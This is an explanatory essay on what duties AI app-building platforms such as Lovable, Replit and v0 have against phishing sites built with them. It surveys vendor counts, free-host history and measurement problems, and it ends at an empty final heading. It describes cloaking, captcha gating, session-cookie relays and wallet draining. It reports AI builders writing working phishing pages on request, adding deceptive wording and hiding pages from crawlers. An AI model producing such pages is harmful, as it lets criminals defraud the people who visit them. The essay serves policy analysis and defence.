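# What duties should AI app-building platforms have to prevent abuse of the software they host?

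## How does a prompt become a live app, and what kinds of abuse follow?

An app-building platform generates software from a written request and publishes it on its own hosting. Lovable, Replit and v0 (which belongs to the hosting company Vercel) all work this way. Someone who has never written code can ask for a booking page for a dog-grooming business and have it on the public web a few minutes later.

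Criminals use the same services for hosted abuse, the harmful use of software or pages that a platform publishes. Much of it is phishing, which tricks people into giving passwords, card details or other secrets to an impostor. The duties platforms should have to prevent this depend a good deal on what they can see and when.

### A fake UPS page

In June 2025, researchers at the email-security company Proofpoint found nearly 3,500 emails impersonating the parcel carrier UPS. The links in them led to a fake UPS site on Lovable, some through a second Lovable page, according to Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*. The site asked for personal information and card details, then for the code sent by text message, and forwarded everything to a channel on the messaging service Telegram.

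The campaign's site came from a public Lovable project named "ups-flow-harvester", which anyone could copy and rebrand by typing a request. Proofpoint reported the project, and Lovable removed it.

### From request to live page

To build an app on Lovable, a user first creates an account, which under Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026) may require information "such as your email address and a password". Lovable bills paying customers through Stripe or a similar payment firm, but free users don't go through that firm. In 2025, free users could make up to five requests a day, and according to Proofpoint one long request was enough to create a full website.

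The user then types the request, and Lovable passes it to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model may be Lovable's own or come from a supplier such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. According to Lovable's *FAQ*, Lovable, not the user, chooses the model. Lovable and the model provider could each refuse the request at this point. Apparently neither did in the first half of 2025, when Proofpoint's researchers made working phishing sites with one or two requests and met no objection. Lovable also added deceptive wording of its own to keep visitors engaged. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about a similar project, it answered that building such a site would violate OpenAI's policies. One exchange is thin evidence, but it suggests that refusal was technically possible at the time.

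Lovable users can edit the generated code by hand. They can also export it and run the app on another company's servers, in which case the builder and the host are different firms. But they cannot start a Lovable project by importing existing code from a site like GitHub, so Lovable's own system wrote the first version of nearly every app at a Lovable address, even if the user pasted in other code later.

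An app that stores data also needs a database. Lovable's users can choose its built-in database, which runs on infrastructure from suppliers such as Supabase, or connect a Supabase project. The UPS page sent the data it stole straight to Telegram, so a database supplier may have seen no sign of the theft. Cutting off a database also would not take a page down, because Lovable hosts pages separately from their data.

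Publishing on Lovable takes two clicks. The platform suggests an address under its own domain, such as name.lovable.app, and runs a quick security scan while the publishing dialog is open. The scan checks database access rules, third-party software components and linked services for flaws that an honest owner might have left by accident. It does not check for abuse, so a fake UPS page with sound database settings would pass. By default, the scan's findings do not block publication.

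A paying customer can use a custom domain in place of the subdomain. Lovable will register one, or the customer can bring one from an outside registrar. In the second case, the registrar controls the domain and Lovable only serves the page. Finally, a visitor opens the link, and the browser may check it against a blocklist, a list of addresses that browsers, mail filters or security tools block.

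| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The request and the code that its model writes | The writing of the code, but not a page that is already live |
| Builder | The account, the requests and every draft | The account, the project and the copying of it |
| Host (the same company as the builder, for a free subdomain) | The live page and its traffic | The page itself |
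| Database supplier | Stored records and database activity | The app's data functions, while the page stays up |
| Registrar | The customer behind a custom domain | The custom domain, but not a free subdomain |
| Payment firm | Paying customers, and sellers who take payments through an app | A subscription or a checkout |
| Browser or mail filter | The address, and whatever loads for the visitor | Visits by its own users |

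The UPS template came from a free project on a free subdomain, so the registrar and the payment firm probably had no information about it. A fake shop that charges real cards has to get past a payment company, and Paddle, which handles payments inside Lovable apps, may ask sellers for extra documents. A page that only records card numbers doesn't need a payment company. Only Lovable could see the account, the code and the live page together.

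### Features that matter for abuse

Free publishing matters most, I​n the plain sense that a criminal loses nothing when a page comes down.

Publishing to a Lovable address is free on every plan, and anyone with the link can open the app unless the owner restricts it. Replit's Starter Plan is stricter, allowing one free published app, which goes offline after 30 days. But the limit is per account, and a person with ten email addresses may be able to open ten accounts. Thirty days is also probably long enough for a campaign like the UPS one.

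Lovable and Replit both let users copy other people's projects, which they call remixing. In mid-2025 any Lovable user could copy any site from a free account, so a criminal could repurpose an honest site as easily as a malicious template. The technology news site The Stack reports that Lovable projects had become private by default by December 2025, and Lovable now leaves public remixing off unless the owner enables it. Turning remixing off does not remove copies that other people have already made, so those copies may remain online even after a malicious template is removed. On Replit a copy links back to its source, which should make related malicious pages easier to trace.

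Free sites also carry a badge, "Edit with Lovable" or "Made with Replit". On a page impersonating UPS, the badge is a clue that the page is fake, though few visitors would notice it. Both companies let paying customers remove the badge.

An app's web address can also make a scam harder to spot or block. Lovable tells customers that a custom domain "looks more trustworthy", which is true to human readers, but a criminal with a paid plan can use one too. A free subdomain comes with the browser padlock and shares a domain with a very large number of honest apps, so a mail filter that blocked all of lovable.app would block those apps as well. *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites* (Bordjiba and De la Hoz, 2025) describes criminals who hosted even the stolen company logos on Vercel's servers. It explains that a page with all its parts on one trusted platform looks more legitimate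 and gives detection tools less to catch.

Internet providers sometimes block honest users' sites along with abusive ones. Many Lovable sites share a single IP address. When a provider blocks that address because of one site, others stop loading for the provider's customers, and Lovable cannot lift the block.

### Kinds of hosted abuse

In February 2025 Proofpoint tracked a credential phishing campaign that sent emails about shared files to more than 5,000 organisations. The links opened a Lovable page with an arithmetic puzzle, and anyone who solved it went on to a fake Microsoft sign-in page. That page relayed the login as the victim typed, so the criminals got the password, the one-time code and the session cookie (the token that keeps a browser signed in).

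The UPS page is an example of card theft. In wallet draining, the cryptocurrency equivalent, a page persuades visitors to connect a digital wallet and then empties it. Proofpoint found a Lovable page that impersonated Aave, a cryptocurrency finance platform, and forwarded visitors to a second site that asked them to connect their wallets. Other pages deliver malware. In July 2025, a German-language campaign used a Lovable page that posed as a secure site for collecting an invoice, and the download installed a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely.

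In the Microsoft, Aave and invoice campaigns, the Lovable page did little or nothing except redirect visitors, and the theft or the malicious file was elsewhere. Anyone who inspected only the code on Lovable would have found a puzzle, a logo or a download button. The puzzles also block automated visitors, which makes them similar to cloaking, where scanners are shown a harmless page and victims the harmful one.

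A brand clone copies a company's name, logo and layout. The Israeli security firm Red Access found Lovable sites that posed as Bank of America, FedEx, Trader Joe's and McDonald's, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*. Cloning is usually a means to one of the thefts above, but Lovable's *Platform Rules* (2026) treat one-to-one copies of known commercial sites, with their names and logos, as malicious even if they collect nothing. This rule is much easier to apply than one about intent, but it also prohibits a student from rebuilding a famous home page for practice.

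Apps that make sexual images of people without their consent pose a different problem, because the visitors are willing customers and the person in the photograph may never learn that the page exists. Victims of the UPS page, by contrast, had a reason to complain about it. Lovable's rules ban using AI to simulate nudity in an image, but the ban doesn't show how many such apps exist.

### Malicious apps and leaky ones

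Security researchers also find many legitimate apps that leak data. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports on work by the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field, which located 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive and examined the 34,545 that stored data with Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to a visitor who had not logged in, and 7,403 of them exposed email addresses. Some of the records must have been meant to be public, such as a shop's price list, but few people mean to publish a table of email addresses. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), a study of software that people make by describing it to an AI, found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the deployed apps.

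Responsibility for the leaks is disputed. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, describes database rules in Lovable-generated sites that were too weak to stop strangers from reading or changing the data. Lovable contests the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data.

Red Access found both leaky apps and phishing pages in the same investigation, and both can expose personal data to people who would misuse it. The owner of a leaky app generally wants to fix the leak, so a warning and a "fix" button are a sensible remedy. But someone running a phishing page already knows what it does, and a warning only gives them time to move it. From here on, this section considers only the duties that concern malicious apps.

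### A host that also writes the page

An ordinary web host receives finished files and has to work out what they are for. An AI app builder's customer describes the purpose in plain words before the page exists, and the builder's own system then writes the page. The builder can therefore refuse earlier than a host can. The page is also harder to describe as purely the customer's work, however courts treat that point. Lovable's terms give users ownership of what the AI produces and make them responsible for checking it. Those terms can settle matters between Lovable and its customer, but the person who typed a card number into the fake UPS page never agreed to them.

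The builder's advantage is limited, partly because a request alone may not reveal a scam. An honest courier firm would also ask for a parcel page with a payment form. Criminals can also avoid the platform. Bordjiba and De la Hoz point to free copies of v0 on GitHub that anyone can run themselves.

The measures a platform can take against abuse fall into three groups. The first, onboarding friction, is any check, cost, limit or delay a user meets before being able to publish. Confirming an email address is a light form of friction. A heavier form is an identity check, which banks call "know your customer", where the platform verifies who the user is. Friction might have stopped the UPS page before it was published, but the dog groomer would have faced the same friction.

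Scanning is the automated inspection of requests, code or published pages for signs of abuse. Lovable told Proofpoint that in July 2025, a month after the UPS campaign, it introduced detection that runs while users type their requests, along with a daily scan of published projects. Either would easily have caught a project with "harvester" in its name. Cases with ambiguous signs are harder, because scanners start to produce false positives, which are honest projects wrongly flagged as abusive.

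Takedown is the removal or disabling of a published app or page, often after a notice, which is a report telling the platform that particular content is unlawful or abusive. Lovable owns every lovable.app subdomain and can reclaim one, generally with seven days' warning but without any in cases of abuse. In its *Phishing/Fraud Report*, Lovable promises to act within 24 hours on confirmed violations, and users who think it has made a mistake can appeal. Lovable took down the UPS page, but only after the emails had gone out, because Proofpoint discovered the page through them.

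## How much abuse do these platforms host?

Nobody outside the companies knows how much abuse their platforms host. Most public figures come from security vendors, and each vendor counts what its own products block or its analysts happen to find. These figures show that abuse is routine on several platforms, but they are too rough to show which platform is worst or whether any of them is improving.

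### Conflicting pictures of Lovable

The largest figure for a single app-building platform comes from Proofpoint, which flagged tens of thousands of Lovable web addresses in emails as threats every month between February and August 2025. The fake Microsoft sign-in campaign alone involved hundreds of thousands of messages and reached more than 5,000 organisations. The Aave campaign involved nearly 10,000 messages.

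Another security company, Trend Micro, searched over roughly the same months for a narrower kind of abuse, fake captcha pages. These pose as a test for telling humans from bots, then send the visitor to a phishing site. Trend Micro found 52 such sites on Vercel, 43 on Lovable and 3 on Netlify, another web host. The campaigns grew sharply from February to April, died down, and picked up again in August.

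Part of the gap probably comes from counting addresses rather than sites. An address in an email filter's records can be a full link, and criminals often send each recipient a slightly different link to the same page, so one site can produce thousands of addresses. Proofpoint doesn't say whether it merged them. It does report that Lovable took down a single cluster with hundreds of domains in a week, so there were at least hundreds of abusive sites. The published facts are consistent with anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of sites a month.

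Adding the vendors' totals wouldn't help, because they overlap. One Lovable page, with "captcha-office-redirect" in its name, appears in both vendors' published samples.

Lovable appears to host only a small share of phishing pages in the newest large count. *How legitimate cloud platforms enable phishers to bypass MFA*, published on Securelist, the research blog of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, reports that from August 2025 to July 2026 Kaspersky's products blocked 224,984 different subdomains that criminals used for phishing on cloud hosts and decentralised networks, with more than 390,000 phishing pages in total. Cloudflare Pages, a free hosting service, had 24.9% of the links. Vercel had 13.8%, GitHub Pages 13.7% and Netlify 10.0%. Lovable and Replit are not in the top ten, where Microsoft Azure came last with 1.0%. If Kaspersky included Lovable in the comparison, and if the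 percentages refer to the 390,000 pages, then Lovable had at most about 3,900 of them in a year, whereas Proofpoint was flagging several times that many Lovable addresses in a month.

Several things could explain this discrepancy. Abuse may really have fallen, since Lovable introduced its daily scan in July 2025, just before the period Kaspersky's data covers. Kaspersky may also see different attacks, since the US government banned new sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024. Or Kaspersky's list of cloud hosts may never have included Lovable's domain. No public evidence shows which explanation is right.

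### Which of the sites did AI make?

*VibeScams* (Rubín, Kramár and Zíka, 2025) gives the largest count specific to AI-made sites. The three researchers work for Gen, the company behind Norton antivirus, and studied 40 AI website builders. From January to the end of August 2025, Gen blocked about 140,000 malicious sites from these builders, or roughly 580 a day. Nearly half were ordinary phishing pages that copied a familiar login, and about a quarter targeted cryptocurrency.

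It isn't clear that AI made all 140,000 malicious pages. The post lists 15 example addresses: six on Webflow, five on Typedream, and one each on Replit, Squarespace, Elementor and Odoo. Webflow and Squarespace sold drag-and-drop website builders for years before they added AI, and customers can still make pages there by hand. Rubín and colleagues don't explain how they distinguished AI-made pages from handmade ones. If they counted every malicious page on any builder that offers AI, then the 140,000 figure measures abuse on website builders in general.

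Vercel's numbers have the same problem because its domain serves sites that programmers wrote and uploaded as well as apps from v0. Neither Trend Micro's 52 sites nor Kaspersky's 13.8% therefore measures abuse of v0. (Trend Micro suggests that attackers may simply be more used to Vercel and Netlify, which are older than Lovable.) Bordjiba and De la Hoz linked v0 itself to fake sign-in pages, and Okta's researchers reproduced the method, but they published no count.

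Unit 42, the research team of the firewall company Palo Alto Networks, found that website generators made up 40.4% of the AI services that criminals misused for phishing, ahead of writing assistants at 29.6% and chatbots at 10.5%. The 40.4% figure is often repeated, but it is a share and doesn't show how many phishing pages there were. The data also include a good deal of abuse that had little to do with AI. Criminals used the writing assistants to host plain pages with a button for viewing a document, and Unit 42 saw no clear sign that they had used the AI. Malwarebytes' *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (February 2026) repeated what seem to be the same percentages as a finding about "AI-assisted phishing campaigns", which is a stronger claim than Unit 42 made.

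A small count from autumn 2026 separates pages made with a platform's AI builder from pages the platform only hosted. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, also hosts small web apps called Spaces. Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers used Hugging Face's AI site builder to create fake Microsoft login pages*, reports that the security firm Aikido found 42 phishing pages there, impersonating 28 brands. Hugging Face's AI site builder, DeepSite, had produced 29 of them. The other 13, nearly a third, used only the hosting. The sample is tiny, but none of the larger counts makes this distinction.

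There is also an error in the other direction, because criminals can put AI-made pages on custom domains. *Vibe Coding* (2026), by the threat-intelligence company KELA, describes copies of a government agency's login page on newly registered lookalike domains. KELA could connect them to Lovable only because the criminals had forgotten to replace Lovable's icon in the browser tab. Malwarebytes found a clone of its own website on a separate domain, with a tag in the code that named v0. A more careful criminal would delete the icon and the tag, and without the free subdomain, the site can then look like any other. Luke Wood of Netcraft, a company that finds and takes down phishing sites, says in *How the Rise of AI 'Vibe Coding' Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut* that spotting AI-made sites "is not an exact science".

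Counting by subdomain therefore picks up some handmade pages and leaves out some AI-made ones. Nobody has measured which error is bigger.

### Emails, pages and victims

In June, Kaspersky (2026) reported more than 8,000 phishing emails in 30 days that used Tencent EdgeOne Pages, a Chinese service for building and hosting web apps with AI. Those emails might have linked to hundreds of pages or only a handful. The UPS campaign in the previous section sent nearly 3,500 emails using one fake site and a redirect page. In March, Kaspersky (2026) reported that criminals had used Bubble, a no-code app builder, to make intermediary apps between the email and the phishing page. It's debatable whether such an app should count as a phishing page.

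Email filters also check only email. Proofpoint mentions Lovable links in text messages, and Kaspersky (2025) found that some visitors to Lovable-built sites posing as crypto wallets and antivirus tools came from search engines.

Kaspersky uses different units for the same figure. On Securelist it reports 390,000 "phishing pages", but in its press release of 20 August it calls them "attacks" (Kaspersky, 2026), though a single page can serve thousands of attacks or none. Hiru News, a Sri Lankan outlet, published almost the same text with a figure of 209,000. One number may come from an early draft or measure something different. Still, a figure that nearly doubles between two versions of a press release shouldn't carry much weight in an argument about legal duties.

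None of these figures measures the number of victims. Gen protected nearly 190,000 users from the 140,000 sites, or fewer than 1.4 users per site, so most of the sites can have reached very few of Gen's customers. A blocked visit also probably didn't lead to a theft. The losses fall on people whose software didn't block the page, and the vendor has no record of those losses.

*Operation Fashion Weak* (2026) gives rare figures on the scale of abuse. Sicuranext, a security company, traced a phishing email to a server that criminals had used to build more than a thousand fake shops impersonating 71 brands. The criminals had stolen almost 10,000 sets of card details, or about ten per shop, though a few shops may account for most of them. No comparable figure exists for Lovable, Replit or v0.

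Nearly everyone publishing these figures sells security products or services. Okta's post on v0 recommends Okta's own phishing-resistant login, Gen's ends by promoting Norton 360, and Netcraft's advertises its takedown times. Even so, the platforms confirmed several of the findings by acting on them. Lovable removed the cluster of hundreds of domains, and Vercel restricted access to the sites that Okta reported. Selection bias is a bigger worry. A vendor that finds very little abuse on a builder has no reason to write a blog post about it, so builders with little abuse mostly go unmentioned. Trend Micro's report of three Netlify sites is about the closest thing to a negative result in the public record.

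### Counts and rates

One platform that Netcraft tracks received fewer than 250 reports in January 2025 and more than 4,000 a month by October. On another, AI-related attacks rose in roughly a year from about 10 a month to more than 1,500 in March 2026. Netcraft doesn't name either platform or give its size.

These platforms were growing fast, which could account for much of the increase in abuse. If the first platform hosted sixteen times as many apps in October as in January, an app on it was no more likely to be abusive in October. The 150-fold rise on the other platform is harder to explain by growth alone, although it looks especially large because it started from only ten attacks a month.

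Suppose there are two platforms, with invented numbers:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Published apps | 2,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Abusive apps | 4,000 | 500 |
| Abusive apps per 1,000 | 2 | 10 |

Platform A hosts 4,000 abusive apps, eight times as many as Platform B, so a vendor's league table would rank it first. But an app on Platform B is five times as likely to be abusive. A is therefore the bigger problem for protecting the public, although B looks worse when the aim is to work out which company is careless. A rule based on counts would penalize A for being popular, but A could dismiss 4,000 phishing pages as negligible if the rule used rates instead.

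Rates are also easy to distort. If Platform A deleted 1.5 million abandoned test projects, its rate would rise from 2 to 8 per 1,000, though the danger to visitors would not change. Leaving them online keeps the rate low without making visitors any safer.

Fast takedown can make a platform look worse. A criminal whose page stays up for a month needs only one page that month. If the host removes each page within a day, the same criminal may need thirty, and the stricter host then appears to have thirty times as much abuse. The number of people who visited abusive pages before removal would be a much better measure than the number or rate of abusive sites, but only the platforms have the data to calculate it.

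Outsiders can only partly count the projects these platforms host. The search of a public web archive mentioned earlier found 159,041 Lovable projects, and Red Access told Axios that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible assets from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. Dividing Proofpoint's monthly count of addresses by either number would not give a meaningful abuse rate, because the units and dates don't match. Red Access could in principle have given a rate, because it also found the brand clones on Lovable. Axios doesn't report how many there were, only that Lovable had begun to review and remove them.

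The closest figure to a published abuse rate comes from Unit 42's data, in which website generators account for 4.3% of the use of AI services but 40.4% of the services misused for phishing, about nine times their share of use. Some of this over-representation is unavoidable, because phishing pages have to be on the web and website generators are made to put pages there. Even a well-run builder would probably attract more phishing than a meeting assistant.

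### What AI generation adds

Criminals could already set up phishing sites before these platforms existed. They used phishing kits, which are ready-made packages of fake pages and scripts that collect passwords. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023 and found that most relied on simple, well-known techniques. Proofpoint concedes that it was always possible to copy an existing website's code.

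Free hosting already existed, too. Cloudflare Pages, GitHub Pages and Netlify all publish files that customers made elsewhere, and together they accounted for almost half of the phishing links in Securelist's data. Soon after Aikido's 42 pages came to light, The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware Lures* (2026) reported 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces that promoted fake game cheats, along with 1,559 code repositories on GitHub. According to Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #22* (2026), about 175 accounts were behind the Spaces, an average of 20 each. Neither report connects the Spaces to DeepSite.

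Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the best direct test of AI-generated phishing pages in *PhishGen*. They had 14 language models write fake login pages for Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and Wells Fargo, and compared the results with 64 real phishing kits aimed at the same brands. They then ran the pages to check whether a password typed into the form was saved. Of the AI-written pages that loaded, 38.7% worked from start to finish, against 57.8% of the kits. Human raters gave the AI pages an average of 2.02 out of 5 for resemblance to the real site. The most common failure was accepting the password but not saving it.

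Those averages probably understate what a criminal could get from an app-building platform. Three of the stronger models beat the kits, with success rates between 70.9% and 89.7%, and commercial builders tend to use strong models. GPT-4.1, one of the best performers, dates from April 2025 and is now well behind the leading models. A builder with its own database also handles storage, the step where many of the test pages failed. However, Ji and colleagues tested models rather than builders, and deliberately left out hosting.

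AI seems to widen the range of targets. Netcraft sees fraudsters cloning the login pages of human-resources software and staff benefits portals, which employees trust but the general public may never have heard of. Sellers of phishing kits have less reason to cover such portals, but an AI builder can copy one on request. In the trends report for the second quarter of 2026 from APWG (2026), an industry group that collects phishing data, a contributor also describes attacks on many organisations that phishers had never targeted before, especially in telecoms. The contributor doesn't attribute these attacks to AI, but they are consistent with AI widening the range of targets.

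With AI, criminals who may not be able to code can also use tricks that used to require some skill. *Reputation Radar #22* reports that the criminals behind the DeepSite pages asked the builder to hide them from Google's and Bing's crawlers and from common automated tools, a technique called cloaking. Some also asked for the page to reject the first password, so that the victim would type it again.

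Criminals who rent a kit such as Darcula or Lighthouse also have to pay another criminal every month, and police can try to trace those payments. A free builder account may leave only a throwaway email address.

Evidence that all this has increased the total amount of phishing is weak. In the first quarter of 2026, when Netcraft's second platform passed 1,500 attacks a month, the APWG contributor Crane Authentication saw slightly less phishing by web link than in the previous quarter. One firm's figures for one quarter prove little, but they are what one would expect if criminals were mostly switching tools. The Malwarebytes clone looks like such a switch, because the impersonation was already years old when v0 made it more convincing. Someone registered the domain in 2019 and began adding Malwarebytes branding in 2022. The site later went blank, then came back as a full copy with v0's tag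 in the code.

Much of what these platforms offer criminals is what free hosts have always offered, a free page on a domain that people and filters trust. Requiring the AI to refuse suspicious requests would do nothing about pages that people write elsewhere and upload to a host like Vercel, and little about a bland page with a single button. Rules for hosts would also miss some abuse. The thousand fake shops that Sicuranext found ran on a couple of megabytes of code written by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, and the criminals operated them from a single server without an app-building platform.

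## What happened when free web hosts were abused?

Phishers used free website builders for years before AI could write a page for them. The most detailed study of that period is *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh, 2022). It describes FreePhish, a system that researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington built to watch for phishing pages on 17 free builders, including Weebly, Wix, WordPress, Google Sites and Glitch. From November 2022 to May 2023, FreePhish found 31,405 phishing addresses in posts on Twitter and Facebook. The pages impersonated 109 brands.

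### Why free builders suited phishers

Before building FreePhish, the researchers collected 4.5 million links that people had posted on the two networks between January 2020 and August 2022. Of these, 25,200 led to pages on the 17 builders that at least two security tools had flagged as phishing. Two students checked 5,000 of the flagged pages by hand and confirmed that 4,656 were phishing.

The confirmed phishing pages benefited from the builder's reputation. Many detection tools treat a new domain as a warning sign, because phishers usually register new domains and soon lose them. The median domain age was 13.7 years for the builder pages, compared with 71 days for phishing pages on their own domains.

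The builder's security certificate also helped hide phishing pages. A site on a new domain normally needs its own certificate, which goes into a public log that anti-phishing companies watch. Pages made with the builder shared its certificate, so they never showed up in the log. One phishing page on Google Sites had the same certificate as YouTube. Search engines were little help in finding the pages, since Google had indexed only 4.1% of the 25,200 pages, and 44.7% contained a tag asking search engines to leave them out.

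Templates also made the phishing pages' code look ordinary. On Weebly, the code of phishing pages and honest pages had a median similarity of 79.4%, so a tool that looked for unusual code would have had few differences to detect. Lovable's apps probably resemble one another in the same way.

### How FreePhish found the pages

Every ten minutes FreePhish collected new posts, saved each linked builder page and passed it to a classifier, a program that had learned to tell phishing from honest pages using 4,656 examples of each. The classifier weighed about 20 features, such as suspicious words in the address, a login form or links that led nowhere. Saha Roy and colleagues added two that were specific to free builders: the tag that keeps search engines away, and code that hides the builder's banner. (The "Edit with Lovable" badge is a banner of the same kind.)

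In tests, the classifier was right 97% of the time and took a median of 2.8 seconds per page. A more elaborate tool, PhishIntention, scored 96% and took 11.3 seconds.

Half the test pages were phishing, though, and the proportion must be far lower in ordinary posts. If one page in ten were phishing, the same error rates would mean that more than a quarter of the flagged pages were legitimate. The researchers say they included a page in the data only if at least two security tools detected it, which should have removed many of these mistakes. Any that remained would make the blocklists look worse than they were, because a legitimate page that nobody blocked would count as a miss.

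### What the blocklists and hosts did

For comparison, the researchers took an equal number of self-hosted phishing pages (pages on domains that didn't belong to a free builder) from the same two networks. They checked both groups against four blocklists every ten minutes. Of these, Google Safe Browsing matters most to the public, because Chrome and Firefox show a red warning page for sites on it.

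| | Builder pages caught | Median delay | Self-hosted pages caught | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 18.4% | 6 h 1 min | 74.2% | 51 min |
| PhishTank | 4.1% | 7 h 11 min | 17.4% | 2 h 30 min |
| OpenPhish | 11.7% | 13 h 20 min | 30.5% | 2 h 21 min |
| APWG eCrimeX | 32.9% | 8 h 54 min | 47.9% | 4 h 26 min |
| Removal by the host | 29.4% | 9 h 43 min | 77.5% | 3 h 47 min |

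The delays cover only the pages that were eventually caught, so they flatter everyone.

The Safe Browsing figure is unreliable. Saha Roy and colleagues give 18.4% as the share caught within a week, but elsewhere they report about 31% within a day, and the share caught within a week can't be the smaller of the two. Their separate figures for the 17 builders work out at about 45% overall. This is still far below the 74.2% for self-hosted pages, so the gap is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

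The researchers also tested 76 other security tools, including browser extensions. After a week, nine of them had flagged the median self-hosted page, and four had flagged the median builder page.

FreePhish reported every phishing page to the builder hosting it, with a screenshot and the name of the impersonated brand, so the builders didn't have to find the pages themselves. They still removed fewer than a third. Wix removed 64.6%, 000webhost 59.0% and Weebly 58.6%, with median delays between 45 minutes and a little over two hours. Google Sites, Blogspot, SharePoint, GitHub Pages and WordPress each removed less than 10%. Google and Microsoft own four of those five, and could surely have afforded to do what Wix did.

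Some pages were harder to judge. About 14% of the addresses had no field for a password or card number. On Google Sites, 539 pages had only a button leading to a phishing page elsewhere, and 427 displayed an outside phishing page inside a frame. More than half of the SharePoint addresses led to malicious downloads stored on other sites. A reviewer who opened one of these pages without clicking anything might reasonably have seen nothing wrong. The Lovable page that led to the fake Microsoft login worked the same way.

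### Five years of counts

Interisle, an American consulting firm, has counted phishing on "subdomain providers" since 2020. These include website builders and free hosts, as well as services such as DuckDNS that only supply a name pointing to a server elsewhere. Interisle counts each phishing site once, however many links lead to it, so its figures are easier to interpret than most vendors' totals.

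The counts below come from Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2023*, *Phishing Landscape 2024* and *Phishing Landscape 2025*. Each study covers the twelve months to the end of April.

| Study | Attacks on subdomain providers | Share of all phishing | Top five providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 74,315 | 10.7% | Google, Hostinger, Weebly, DynDNS, ChangeIP |
| 2022 | 143,506 | 12.8% | Google, DuckDNS, Weebly, Hostinger, No-IP |
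| 2023 | 302,086 | 16.3% | DuckDNS, Google, Hostinger, Weebly, Replit |
| 2024 | 454,948 | 24% | Google, DuckDNS, Weebly, CentralNIC, Hostinger |
| 2025 | 256,026 | 13% | Cloudflare, Webflow, Google, Weebly, GitBook |

Only Google and Weebly made the top five every year. Replit was fifth in the 2023 study with 16,256 attacks, well before it became known for AI. Vercel was sixth in 2025 with 21,442, nearly four times its total the year before. Vercel names each free subdomain after the customer's project, and phishers used this to impersonate PancakeSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, on hundreds of subdomains with names like "pancake-swapv2". A check on project names would have caught many of these with little effort, though it would also have stopped some developers building honest tools for PancakeSwap's users.

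The fall in the 2025 study came almost entirely from Google's services, mainly Blogspot, the address of its Blogger service. Interisle's data in the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* show that the total then rose again, to 432,990 attacks in the year to April 2026 from 202,585 the year before. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) attributes the latest rise to much heavier use of other providers' subdomains.

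The 202,585 figure is a revision. Interisle first published 256,026 for the same year, and the Center gives no reason for the reduction. The rise is 69% from the original figure and 114% from the revised one.

All phishing in Interisle's data grew by 117% over the same year, so the subdomain providers' share stayed at about 10%. Some of the growth may reflect better reporting, since the number of phishing reports Interisle collected also nearly doubled. The Cybercrime Information Center counted 102,947 phishing attacks hosted on subdomain providers in the newest quarter, May to July 2026, compared with 105,785 a year earlier. If Interisle's list of providers includes the AI app builders, any phishing they have added is too small to show in the total.

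### Did the phishers move?

The standard objection to putting duties on a single company or type of company is that abuse will move to another provider when one becomes harder to use, which is called displacement. The 2025 study appears at first to show this. Phishing attacks hosted on Google's services fell from 258,347 to 30,703, while those hosted on Webflow rose from 3,067 to 33,418.

The figures don't fit well with the idea that phishers moved from Google to other providers. Six of the top ten providers had more phishing than the year before, but their combined increase was only about half of Google's decrease. Interisle also doesn't report that Google had made Blogspot harder to abuse, so there is no reason to think anything pushed the phishers out.

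Part of the peak came from one campaign. Between December 2023 and April 2024, phishers impersonating the Russian gas company Gazprom used at least 44,461 Blogspot subdomains to send people to a fake Gazprom site. Those subdomains had only 6,715 different names, apparently because the same blog could be reached at Blogspot addresses for many countries. So Interisle may have counted the same blog several times, and some of the later fall may just reflect the end of this campaign.

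Phishers may also have moved away from free hosting altogether. Total phishing barely changed between the 2024 and 2025 studies, but the number of domains phishers registered themselves rose from 878,111 to 1,192,794. The rise could reflect a shift from free subdomains to cheap domains, but it could also reflect an unrelated boom in fake road-toll notices, which used thousands of newly registered domains.

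Quick removal did not drive phishers away from Weebly. In the FreePhish study, Weebly was among the fastest and most thorough website builders at removing phishing pages, yet phishing attacks on it rose from 19,035 in Interisle's 2023 study to 24,736 and then 29,934. Quick removal may have caused some of that rise, since phishers replace the pages they lose.

Replit's phishing total fell by 57% in the 2024 study, and by 2025 it had dropped out of the top ten. But Interisle was counting addresses under repl.co, and Replit has since moved published apps to replit.app. Some of the phishing may have moved with them, so the decline may not mean that the platform reduced abuse.

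There is better evidence of displacement from domain registration than from free hosting. When the registry Freenom stopped giving away domain names in 2023, phishers moved to cheap domains elsewhere, and phishing on free subdomains also rose. The free hosts' figures show that phishers readily change hosts, but not that they move because a host is stricter, or that stricter rules for one host would achieve nothing.

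The studies do help in deciding which companies a rule should cover. In the 2025 study, ten providers accounted for 89% of the attacks hosted on subdomain providers, so a rule for large hosts would have covered most of them. But GitBook, which publishes software documentation, only began giving customers gitbook.io subdomains in 2024 and ranked fifth for attacks by the next study. A duty on any company that gives out free subdomains would have covered GitBook from the first day, while one limited to companies already known for abuse would have missed it.

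### Ending the free plan

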